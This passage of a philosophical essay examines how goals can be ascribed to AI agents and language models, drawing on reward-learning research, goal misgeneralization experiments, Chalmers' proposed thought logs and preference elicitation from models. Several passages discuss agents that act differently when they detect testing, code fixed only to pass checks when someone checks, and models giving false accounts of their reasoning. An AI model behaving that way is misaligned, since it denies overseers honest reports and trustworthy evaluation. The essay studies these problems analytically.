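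### What choices identify

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out how much different kinds of evidence reveal about a reward function, even when the evidence is unlimited. The behaviour of an agent that always chooses perfectly reveals only which actions are best in each state. If a robot always goes through the park rather than over the bridge, the park route might be slightly or enormously better.

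An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its goals than one that makes none, if its mistakes follow a known pattern. A common assumption is that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. It then makes small mistakes more often than large ones. Suppose the robot chooses the park nine times as often as the bridge. If β is 1, the park's value must exceed the bridge's by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2.

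The same is true when researchers ask a person which of two recordings of behaviour is better. If she never makes mistakes, her answers reveal only a ranking. If she makes mistakes in the assumed pattern, and compares every possible stretch of behaviour often enough, her answers determine the reward for every step that could actually happen. Researchers could solve the earlier problem of which friend minds the rain more in this way. But they would need to know the pattern, and Skalse and colleagues admit that real people rarely follow it exactly.

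Even when an agent's mistakes follow a pattern, we cannot use its choices to distinguish between reward functions that differ only by potential shaping. We also cannot tell from its choices how an action's reward depends on where the action happens to lead. Suppose a shortcut takes the robot down a street that is flooded half the time. The robot might get a reward of 4 either way, or 10 if the street is flooded and −2 if it is dry. The average is 4 in both cases, so the robot chooses the shortcut equally often.

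This is the arithmetic of Lewis's swap argument, which also kept an average fixed while changing what went into it. But Mary could never observe whether her soup turned into a kangaroo, whereas we can change how often the street floods. If the council repairs the drains and the street floods only one day in ten, the shortcut is still worth 4 on the first interpretation. On the second it is worth

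0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8

If the other route is worth 0, the robot should now avoid the shortcut. A test can therefore distinguish the two interpretations, but someone who relied on the wrong one before the test could make a serious mistake. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever the chances of an action's results change, we can choose any value for that action in the new environment and find a reward function that gives it that value and fits all the old behaviour.

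Their proof assumes that rewards can depend on where an action leads. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that depend only on the state and the action. Under that restriction, the rewards that fit the behaviour of an agent with patterned mistakes in a fixed environment can differ only by potential shaping and by changes to cases the agent has no chance of meeting.

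The choice between reward functions that fit the robot's behaviour doesn't matter if they would all serve our purpose equally well. If the robot will always work in the same streets, we may need only its best route. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) takes a similar approach to games, where recovering the exact reward can be impossible, and looks for a reward that would make a player respond to the others in roughly the same way. This is often enough for engineers, but not for someone who wants to know the robot's goal, because that goal might involve the flooded street.

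### Planners and rewards

So far we have assumed we know how the agent turns its wants into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It represents a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which maps each reward function to a policy covering every situation. The planner includes all the person's biases and bad habits. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

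Suppose that when his alarm rings, Dev goes back to sleep on work days and gets up when he has a flight. The table gives five pairs that fit this policy, with invented numbers. The last column shows what a machine would do if it inferred Dev's reward and tried to maximise it for him.

| Interpretation | Reward on a work day (up, asleep) | Reward on a flight day (up, asleep) | Planner | What the machine does |
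|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be on time | 0.3, 0 | 1, 0 | Adds 0.5 to staying in bed, then picks the higher | Wakes him on both days |
| Wants nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Ignores the reward and follows his routine | Anything |
| Wants whatever he does | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Picks the higher | Wakes him only for flights |
| Wants the opposite of what he does | 0, −1 | −1, 0 | Picks the lower | Wakes him only for work |
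| Wants to be late | −0.3, 0 | −1, 0 | Reverses the rewards, then acts like the first planner | Lets him sleep on both days |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy under some planner. Their one-line proof uses a planner that outputs the agent's actual policy whatever reward function it is given. Dev, who sleeps through his alarm on work days, might therefore want to own a giraffe, with a planner that would make him sleep through the alarm whatever he wanted.

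Watching Dev in more situations won't help, because the proof assumes that we know what he would do in every situation. This makes the problem worse than the ones Skalse and colleagues describe, some of which we could solve by changing the environment. The problem also makes inferring his reward dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Every reward function fits Dev's behaviour, so the machine can't rule that one out.

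### Choosing the simplest pair

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour isn't enough to identify its goals. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. On this measure, "the agent wants nothing", "it wants whatever it does" and "it wants the opposite of what it does" are all about as simple as any other planner and reward that fit the behaviour.

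Suppose the shortest program for everything Dev would ever do has 1,000,000 symbols. Any pair that fits gives us his policy once we add an instruction to run the planner on the reward. If that instruction takes 100 symbols, no pair that fits can be shorter than 999,900. But we can turn the policy into any of the three odd pairs by adding a short instruction, such as "give 1 to whatever this program does, and 0 to everything else". If that also takes 100 symbols, the odd pair has at most 1,000,100, which is at most 200 more than the shortest pair that fits.

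The sensible pair is probably longer, because it has to specify how far each of Dev's actions falls short of what he wants, and his policy doesn't contain that information. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To separate what these people wanted from their bias, we would have to say how strong the bias was and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, so which pair seems sensible depends partly on who is judging. These are good reasons to believe the claim, but they don't prove it, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture.

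We can't use simplicity to determine whether Dev wants to be on time or late, and they don't need the conjecture to show this. Reversing both the reward and the planner turns one interpretation into the other, and this takes only a few symbols. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

### Whether naturalness would do better

Lewis's preference for natural contents is also a preference for a kind of simplicity, but a different kind from the one Armstrong and Mindermann use. They recognise that a program's length depends on its language, and that someone could invent a language in which the sensible planner-reward pair is just "0". They therefore assume a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which operations such as reversing a reward are short. This assumption excludes the invented language but, unlike Lewis's preference, doesn't require the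 language's basic words to stand for natural properties. They also measure the simplicity of the planner and the reward together, whereas eligibility applies to what Dev wants.

Eligibility would count heavily against the interpretation that Dev wants whatever he does. The things he does over his life include sleeping through alarms, catching flights and losing his keys, and they have little in common except that he does them. But eligibility doesn't help with the other odd pairs in the same way. If Dev wants nothing, there is no content that could be unnatural. And being late is just as natural as being on time, so reversing a natural goal gives another natural goal.

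Lewis's requirement of rationalisation deals with these cases better. If Dev's planner ignores his wants or systematically frustrates them, those wants give him no reason to get up for a flight. On Lewis's view, a state that reliably made people avoid being late could hardly be a desire to be late. The theorem therefore shows that simplicity is not enough, but it doesn't refute eligibility as one constraint among several.

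It does show that the goals we ascribe depend heavily on those constraints. Strict rationalisation would exclude even the sensible interpretation, on which Dev wants to be on time but goes back to sleep. It would then favour the interpretation on which he wants whatever he does and never makes a mistake. We need a rule that allows for ordinary weakness in the mornings but excludes a planner that works against its owner. Davidson left open how much confusion such a rule should allow. Ad hoc rules are easy to get round. For example, if a rule required the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated, we could satisfy it by using "wants nothing" in half of Dev's situations and "wants whatever he does" in the rest.

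Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer goals from behaviour we need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They say we can't derive these assumptions from observation, and compare this to Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some such assumptions. These serve much the same purpose as charity, and Davidson likewise argued that an interpreter can't wait for evidence before adopting charity.

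Davidson and Lewis differ from Armstrong and Mindermann on what makes an interpretation correct. For Davidson and Lewis, charity is part of what determines what Dev wants. Armstrong and Mindermann treat normative assumptions more like an informed guess about a reward the agent already has. But they define a reasonable pair as one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, and they stress how much those judgements vary. If human judgement is the only standard, it is unclear what the guess could be right or wrong about.

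Assuming that people are fairly rational also does not rule out some reversed goals. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he does. Both are ordinary human goals, and the call makes sense under either. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that we could tell which goal she has by reading the algorithm in her head, if we knew what its variables stood for.

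### Scoring goals by their predictions

Some researchers, following Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, compare goals by how well they predict behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, apply this to a yellow triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. They compare two kinds of explanation. One treats the triangle as an agent that heads for a balloon and sometimes makes a wrong move. The other treats it as a device that reacts to its last move and whatever is in front of it, for example by turning whenever it meets a wall.

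Each kind of explanation gives the triangle's path a probability, averaged over all the goals or all the devices that it allows. If we start by thinking that the triangle is equally likely to be an agent or a device, then

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device))

The table gives some of their results. The scores are negative natural logarithms of the path's probability, so lower is better.

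| What the triangle did | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as likely if it was an agent as if it was not. We can use this method to find that a goal is a bad explanation, which we couldn't do if we only claimed that everything maximises something.

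But it can find only goals that the researchers have listed. Someone watching the triangle follow the walls might say that it wants to avoid them. The list contains only the four balloons, equally weighted, so avoiding walls is never scored as a goal. Nor is being at the magenta balloon before noon and at the blue one afterwards. The researchers' choice of candidates limits which goals can be ascribed, which is the role Lewis gave to eligibility.

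Orseau and colleagues' assumptions about how agents behave also affect the result. On another path, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then went to a different one. It scored 64.5 as a device. As an agent, it scored 92.1 if agents can't change goals and 30.3 if they can. So the triangle counted as having a goal only if the interpreter allowed it to have two in succession. The researchers accept that the result depends on the observer, and call the probability subjective.

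Later methods also need someone to choose the candidates. *GRAIL* (2026) combines inverse reinforcement learning with goal recognition, which is working out an agent's goal from part of its path. It takes the set of possible goals as an input. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies, one of which tends to produce more goal-directed policies, so the result depends on how we generate the policies.

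MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better a goal predicts an agent's choices than random guessing does. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. It goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The hypothesis that it is pursuing the cheese, but not perfectly, predicts its choices best if it also gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The score is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gives to what the mouse does, minus the same figure for a coin toss:

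(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, and one that ignores the cheese scores 0. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time still scores 0.19, because the method allows an agent to be systematically bad at pursuing its goal. This is another case of Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could give the mouse that runs away a negative score, which amounts to adding a small principle of rationality.

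The score also depends on what we allow the goal to be about. If the goal can be about the mouse's own movements, the trivial utility function gives the highest possible score to any mouse that always does the same thing in the same situation. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other things, such as where the cheese ends up. They mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative, which would again raise the question of how to measure complexity.

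Even a sensible choice of variables may not recover the intended goal, as one of their experiments shows. They rewarded an agent for reaching any of several squares on a grid, and the best policy was to go to the nearest ones. When they searched for goals that predicted this behaviour, the agent appeared strongly directed at the nearest squares alone. That narrower goal explains the agent's path better than the goal they gave it, because fewer policies do well at it. We might be able to tell the two goals apart by blocking the nearest squares.

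### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that tests charity more directly. The researchers trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin. The program received a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the program still dealt with the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

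Before the coin moved, most people would have said that the program wanted the coin, because its training rewarded nothing else and a person playing the same game would want the coin too. An interpreter who followed Grandy's principle of humanity, and asked what she would want in the program's place, would have made the same mistake. She couldn't have corrected it by favouring more natural goals, because neither fetching a coin nor going right is gerrymandered.

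Lewis's principles of fit handle the case better, because they cover what an agent would do given evidence it never receives. Even during training, there was a fact about how the program would respond to a coin in the middle of a level. The researchers discovered that fact by moving the coin, and it counts strongly against saying that the program ever simply wanted the coin.

Further tests can distinguish more goals. To test whether the program was heading for the wall at the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues made a wall that it could pass through. In all 114 cases where the program reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. However, the program's critic, the part that estimates how much reward is coming, gave its highest estimates when the program was standing at the wall. The movements and the estimates fit different goals, so it isn't obvious that the program as a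 whole has a single goal.

In another experiment, a program trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Because yellow things resemble one another and diagonal lines do too, an interpreter who knew only about the training could not have used naturalness to predict this choice.

Varying a program's training can change which goal it learns. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places in only 2 per cent of the training levels, the program ran past it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training a program with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for it to find them anywhere in the level.

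Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) instead asked a person to choose the goal in *CoinRun*. When coins were placed at random, a program trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, barely more than the 55.5 per cent for a program that just kept moving right. Their own program was shown some of the new levels, without any reward, and produced two possible reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for going right. After a person chose the coin and the program trained further on that reward, it got the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels. The method is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how it produced those two candidates. The person could say that the designers wanted the coin, but her choice was no evidence of the earlier program's goal, which is what an interpreter is trying to find.

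An interpreter might do better to rely on knowledge of how training works instead of charity. Langosco and colleagues expect programs to learn goals that were correlated with reward during training and that either were easier to learn than the intended goal or brought reward more often. Going right in the game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right end of the level during training, fits this description. But they also say it is generally hard to define a useful prior, or set of starting probabilities, over goals, so for now this knowledge is only a rough guide.

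Testing an agent on new levels helps us to tell whether its goal is to go right or to get the coin, but it can't rule out the goal of going right in every level that anyone ever runs and left in all the others. An interpreter still needs eligibility, or something like it, to reject that goal. A goal that depends on whether anyone is testing the agent is harder to dismiss, because being tested is an ordinary thing to respond to. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that proofs about inferring rewards typically assume that an agent's policy doesn't depend on how we collect the data. If an agent can recognise a test and we can run only finitely many, we may not be able to identify its goal from its behaviour alone.

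## Ascribing goals to language models

If an agent can recognise when people are testing it, an interpreter may have to look inside it, which is easier with a language model than with a person. A language model is a network of simple calculating units trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and companies train these networks further to make chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers with access to a model can read every number in it and rerun it under any conditions they choose. Nobody could know every physical fact about Karl, as Lewis's interpreter did, but someone can come close to knowing that much about a language model.

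### A log of thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers try to build a "thought log", a running record of what a system believes, wants and intends. For a chess program, the log might record a goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and a resulting goal of making that move. Lewis suggested a similar format for Karl's attitudes, in which each entry gives an attitude, its strength, a time and a sentence that expresses its content.

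A list of the concepts active in a network wouldn't be enough to determine its goals. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Identifying a whole proposition wouldn't be enough either, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

To fill in the log, Chalmers would start from the computational facts about a system. These include its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it calculates while handling a particular text). The interpreter then adds any relevant facts about the system's surroundings and works out its attitudes. This follows Lewis, who let the interpreter look inside Karl's head, whereas Davidson's interpreter could use only behaviour. Unlike Lewis, Chalmers starts from the program instead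 of the physics, so it makes no difference what the chips are made of.

Putnam popularized the view that a system's surroundings help determine what its beliefs are about. Suppose identical networks run on Earth and on a planet whose rivers contain a different clear liquid. They do the same calculations, but on this view only the one on Earth has beliefs about water. Chalmers thinks an interpreter can often avoid the difficulty by writing "the clear liquid around here" in the log.

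The interpreter also needs rules that connect numbers with contents. Chalmers finds two main kinds in existing theories, based on information and on use. Under an information rule, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a unit that is active only when a picture contains cats represents cats. Under a use rule, a state represents whatever it leads the system to deal with, so a unit represents cats if boosting it makes the system look for cats. Chalmers says that information rules work well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, while use rules handle abstract ideas better but often leave their content indeterminate. Many theories therefore combine the two, but none is complete.

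### What researchers can read off now

Current methods are better at identifying beliefs, or something like them, than goals. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers changed the part of a language model that mattered most to its answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so that it answered "Rome" instead. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would usually do both.

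Another method uses a probe, a small program trained to predict facts from a network's activations. Researchers trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or describing the board. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) reports that probes could then identify from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers altered the activations so that a black square read as white, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. So the activations carried information about the board and guided play.

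To train a probe, researchers need examples for which they already know the right answer. If the probe is for the colour of a square, they can find the answer by looking at the board. To train a probe for goals, they would need networks whose goals they already knew, but those goals are what they are trying to find out. For this reason, Chalmers says it isn't obvious how to extend probing to goals.

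Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes state their goals in plain English. These statements are more behaviour to interpret, like Mary's answer that she wanted ordinary mushroom soup. They may also be wrong, and Chalmers cites experiments in which models gave false accounts of why they had answered as they did.

A complete record of a model's beliefs would still help, because an interpreter could no longer explain an odd action by inventing a false belief. But it wouldn't settle the model's goals. Lewis's swap argument allowed an interpretation in which Mary has entirely sensible beliefs and orders soup because she wants the small chance of getting a kangaroo.

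### Whether there is one log to recover

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies this old problem to Chalmers's proposal. It argues that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well. There would then be no unique log to recover, and the contents of any log would depend partly on choices the interpreter made beforehand. According to the abstract, we must either reject interpretivism or justify constraints strict enough to leave one interpretation.

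Suppose a chatbot repairs a faulty program until all its tests pass. A log of the chatbot's goals could record that it wanted the program to work or that it wanted the tests to pass. Researchers can distinguish these goals by giving it a program with a badly written test. But no experiment can rule out a third possibility, that it wanted the program to work whenever anyone would check and to fail otherwise.

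Rejecting interpretivism wouldn't remove the difficulty. Someone who thinks a goal is an inner state still has to say what makes that state a desire for working programs, and Chalmers says that rules based on use leave indeterminacies. The better response is to look for further constraints, such as Lewis's preference for natural contents or Williams's appeal to reasons. If some entries are still unsettled, a log could record only what all the acceptable interpretations have in common. The chatbot's log would then record that it wanted the program to work on the occasions when people check, and nothing more.

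A language model also raises a version of the problem about Omar, who might have cared about satisfied users or only about hearing grateful voices. A model that only produces text might have goals about the world or only about words. Chalmers calls this question tricky. He thinks language models can represent the world beyond language, or at least its structure, but this doesn't show that they have goals about it.

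### Libraries and librarians

Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs or desires. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares them to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without having thoughts of their own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend this comparison up to a point. When a photocopier prints "Shakespeare", the word refers to Shakespeare because the word on the original page did. A program that replaced names in existing sentences might print "Plato was born in 1564". That sentence would be new and false, but it would still get its meaning from its sources in much the same way.

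New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre, whom nobody had called by that name before. Lederman and Mahowald think a second task makes the point better. A model draws a picture out of typed characters, names its parts and describes them, so the names refer to things that didn't exist until the model drew them.

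Perhaps the new names get their meaning from someone else's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who rated the model's answers in training, its designers, the user and the reader, and find problems with all of them. The user's intentions, for instance, seem unnecessary. If a random process happened to produce the same request, "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre, though no user had meant anything. The reader is the most promising of these, but a theory based on readers counts too many things as language. If frogs evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before wet days, listeners could learn the weather from them, but the croak wouldn't be a word.

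There would be no puzzle if the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. Interpretivists can say that it did, provided this explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald judge such an explanation by whether its predictions are accurate, cover many different circumstances and are easy to work out. "The apple wants to reach the ground" is easy to use, but we can't use it to predict when apples will want to fall. From "She wants coffee", we can predict that she will buy some now, stop after several cups and perhaps want more tomorrow. Lederman and Mahowald think there is already a case that attributing attitudes to language models passes these tests, but someone who rejects interpretivism needn't accept that the models have attitudes.

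Even if the case succeeds, it does little to help an interpreter ascribe goals. Using a new name for Robespierre requires an intention to refer to him and some beliefs about his life. Using the name doesn't show whether the model wants to please the user, complete the task or do something else.

Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether a language model represents the world and whether its behavior gives reason to ascribe desires to it. They consider five kinds of philosophical theory about representation and conclude that language models satisfy the main condition in each. They are less sure about action. Some programs built on language models can now break a large programming job into parts, edit several files, run tests and change their plans when something fails. A natural explanation is that these programs want to do what the user asked.

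But Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons to doubt that language models have goals. The user sets the goal, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and different stages of training may leave the model with a patchwork of tendencies rather than a set of desires. The first reason seems the weakest, since an employee can want to finish a job someone else gave her.

They think instability may be the most serious threat. Slightly rewording a request can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by different means. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that the one playing chess today has no interest in the poetry another wrote yesterday. Or the model might have a single goal throughout, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. But unless we can say in advance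 which answers would please the user, the second reply fits whatever the model says, like the utility function that rewarded the man for the exact turns he took.

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (May 2026), DeVita objects that interpretivism ascribes too much. We can explain what a robot vacuum cleaner does by saying it wants a clean floor, but DeVita thinks this doesn't describe anything real in the machine. Words such as "believe" and "want" also suggest that a machine has the kinds of states living things have. Chalmers has proposed "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to avoid this suggestion, but DeVita thinks these terms are too thin, and that someone who relied on them might miss whatever is distinctive about a machine's states.

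He prefers diagrams that show how a system gets from a question to an answer. In the diagram closest to desire, the system combines the question with its stored information, ranks the possible outputs relative to some goal and produces the top one. Leaving out the word "want" may stop people from thinking that the system longs for something, but they still have to work out what its goal is. If a chatbot ranks "The sky is blue" above "The sky is green", it might be ranking answers by truth, by how often people say them or by how much the user will like them.

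### Utilities from forced choices

Researchers can ask a model what it prefers instead of looking for goals inside it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They gave 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models pairs of these outcomes and had them choose one from each pair by answering "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

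They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Their method assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with a variance σ² that measures how widely it varies. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ(x) is the area under a bell curve to the left of x. Suppose, with invented figures, that the parrot has an average utility of 1 and a goldfish 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The square root is then 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time.

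Larger models had firmer preferences and were less likely to form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For the largest, the chance of finding a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1 per cent. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers form one. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense. They also report that some models value themselves over humans.

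This is much better evidence than the fact that everything maximises some utility function. Mazeika and colleagues require each outcome to have the same average utility in every comparison, so their utilities don't simply reward whatever a model did, and most possible patterns of answers would fit badly. They also infer how strongly a model prefers one outcome to another from how inconsistently it chooses between them, just as researchers could infer an agent's rewards from its mistakes if they knew what pattern the mistakes followed. If the assumed pattern is right, the model's choices determine its utilities except for the scale's unit and zero point, which are also what differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

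The numbers may not measure desire alone. The researchers describe the options to the model as "observations about the state of the world" and ask which "implied state" it would prefer, so its choice may depend on what it thinks an observation implies. Suppose one option is that a hospital has closed three wards. A model that cares about patients might welcome this if it infers that fewer people are ill, and dislike it if it infers that the hospital has run out of money. The researchers would then record different utilities for two models that wanted the same thing but drew different inferences.

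Combining the answers can also hide how they depend on the form of the question. In this invented example, two models choose the parrot over the goldfish equally often overall, and the two variances again add up to 1.

| | Chooses parrot when it comes first | Chooses parrot when it comes second | Combined | Difference in average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.39 |
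| Model influenced by order | 90% | 40% | 65% | 0.39 |

The first model has a mild preference for parrots. The second prefers whichever animal is listed first, and its preference is stronger when that animal is the parrot. Both models have the same fitted utilities, so a good fit doesn't show that a model would make the same choice however we asked the question.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined a similar problem in surveys that measure which culture's values a language model shares. They tested whether the results reflect the model or the survey's design, whether agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and whether a prompt can reliably make a model answer from a particular culture's perspective. They found that answers shifted with the format of the question, and concluded that such surveys have significant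 limitations.

Their surveys covered different subjects from those of Mazeika and colleagues, who also checked how robust their method was, so they don't refute that work. The two results are compatible, because a model's combined answers might form a consistent ranking even if its separate answers changed with the format. Lewis's principles of fit count against calling such a ranking the model's desires, because they cover what an agent would do in every situation, including when someone words the question differently. There would be stronger evidence that the ranking reflected desires if it also predicted what the model did when it could act, for example by spending a limited budget.

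### What kind of thing is a language model?

On Lewis's later theory, what a state represents depends on its typical role in things of the same kind, such as pocket calculators with the same model number. Lewis didn't discuss language models, so we have to infer how his theory applies to them, and we might assign a language model to any of several kinds.

Suppose a shop instructs a chatbot to play Vince, a salesman who will say anything to sell a warranty. Let S be a pattern of activations that occurs whenever the chatbot settles on a reply. In most conversations, S leads to the reply that helps the user most, but when the chatbot plays Vince, S leads to the reply most likely to sell the warranty.

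| Kind | What counts as typical | What S would be a desire for |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | All conversations with this model | Helping the user |
| Same architecture | All networks with the same layout | Nothing definite |
| Same training family | This model and its close relatives | Helping the user, if S has that role in most of them |
| Same character | All performances of Vince | Selling warranties |

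Architecture seems too broad. Two networks with the same layout may start from different random numbers and learn from different texts, so a pattern that has one role in the first may have an unrelated role in the second. A training family can also be too broad. If a company retrained one member so that S always led it to harm the user, judging it by its family would commit us to saying that it wants to help and fails every time. Lewis allowed exceptions like Karl, who wants fame yet hides from photographers, but this model would be an exception in every conversation.

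The weights correspond most closely to the calculator's model number. Thousands of computers can run copies with the same weights, and we can interpret a copy with a damaged file by what its states do in the other copies. On this view the chatbot still wants to help users while it plays Vince, which sounds odd. But a scheme that covers every conversation might do better by treating S as a desire to give whatever reply the instructions call for, which would explain both the helpful and the dishonest replies.

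We would still have to say which conversations are typical. If they are the ones people have had with the model so far, its goals could change just because more shops start using it to play salesmen. If they include every possible string of text, most of them will be gibberish. Lewis's theory has the same difficulty with people, but people's circumstances vary less than the texts someone can give a language model.

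The answer would be different if, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, each conversation involves a separate agent. Vince would then have his own desires, and we would judge them by what he would have said if the same conversation had gone differently. We could also ascribe goals based on the weights. Chalmers says that a network's weights hold its standing attitudes, which it has even when they are inactive, and its activations hold the ones active at a given time. We could therefore ask about a model's standing goals across all its conversations and about temporary goals within one conversation. When the two conflict, as they may with Vince, "What does the chatbot want?" has no single answer unless we specify which kind of goal we mean.

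### Whether networks sort the world as we do

So far we have described the chatbot's possible goals in our own terms, such as helping users or selling warranties. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that an AI system might have contents that no human language can express. In their example, people in a community are dying younger, and nobody knows why. A program searches medical records, weather reports, traffic data and much else, and identifies a crucial factor, which it detects in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. We have no word for anything these share, and may not even know what sort of thing to look for.

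Davidson held that if we can't translate what seems to be a language, this is evidence that it isn't one. Cappelen and Dever reply that we might see that a program sorts things intelligently even if none of our categories match its own. They also point out that radical interpreters look for beliefs and desires, which such a program might lack. Writing in English doesn't remove the difficulty, because a program that prints "Lucie is high risk" may mean something different by these words than we do.

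We could respond by looking for the closest human content, or by adopting the program's category as our own. Cappelen and Dever warn against adopting the category through a trivial definition. If we define "gloobish" as "having whatever feature makes the program's red light flash", we still understand almost nothing about the feature. A thought log containing "Goal: more gloobish things" would be equally unhelpful.

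They don't think just anything could have content. Someone who says that a pet rock is talking about snow, and that the position of its quartz crystals makes this so, has to explain why crystals should determine that. Someone who ascribes strange contents to a network has to give the same kind of explanation. This is easier for the program in their example than for the rock, because the program's category helps to explain why people are dying.

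Researchers have some evidence about how actual networks sort things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations in terms of a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. Chalmers describes one with 34 million units, about 100 of them active at a time, that researchers applied to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and others seemed to correspond to Rwanda, to sadness and to each of just over half the boroughs of London.

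These are familiar categories, but people could make sense of only just under half the units, and Claude itself did the interpreting. Some units also fit their categories loosely. For example, other bridges could activate the Golden Gate unit, so an interpreter who labels it "Golden Gate Bridge" may be giving a human name to a category with different boundaries.

The units also depend on the autoencoder. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared autoencoders of different sizes and found that larger ones contained information that smaller ones had missed. The researchers also broke units down into simpler ones. A unit for Einstein, for example, could divide into parts related to science, Germany and fame. So we can't assume that the units an autoencoder finds are the network's basic concepts. But the network may still have categories,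 just as we have a concept of Einstein even though we can describe him as a famous German-born scientist.

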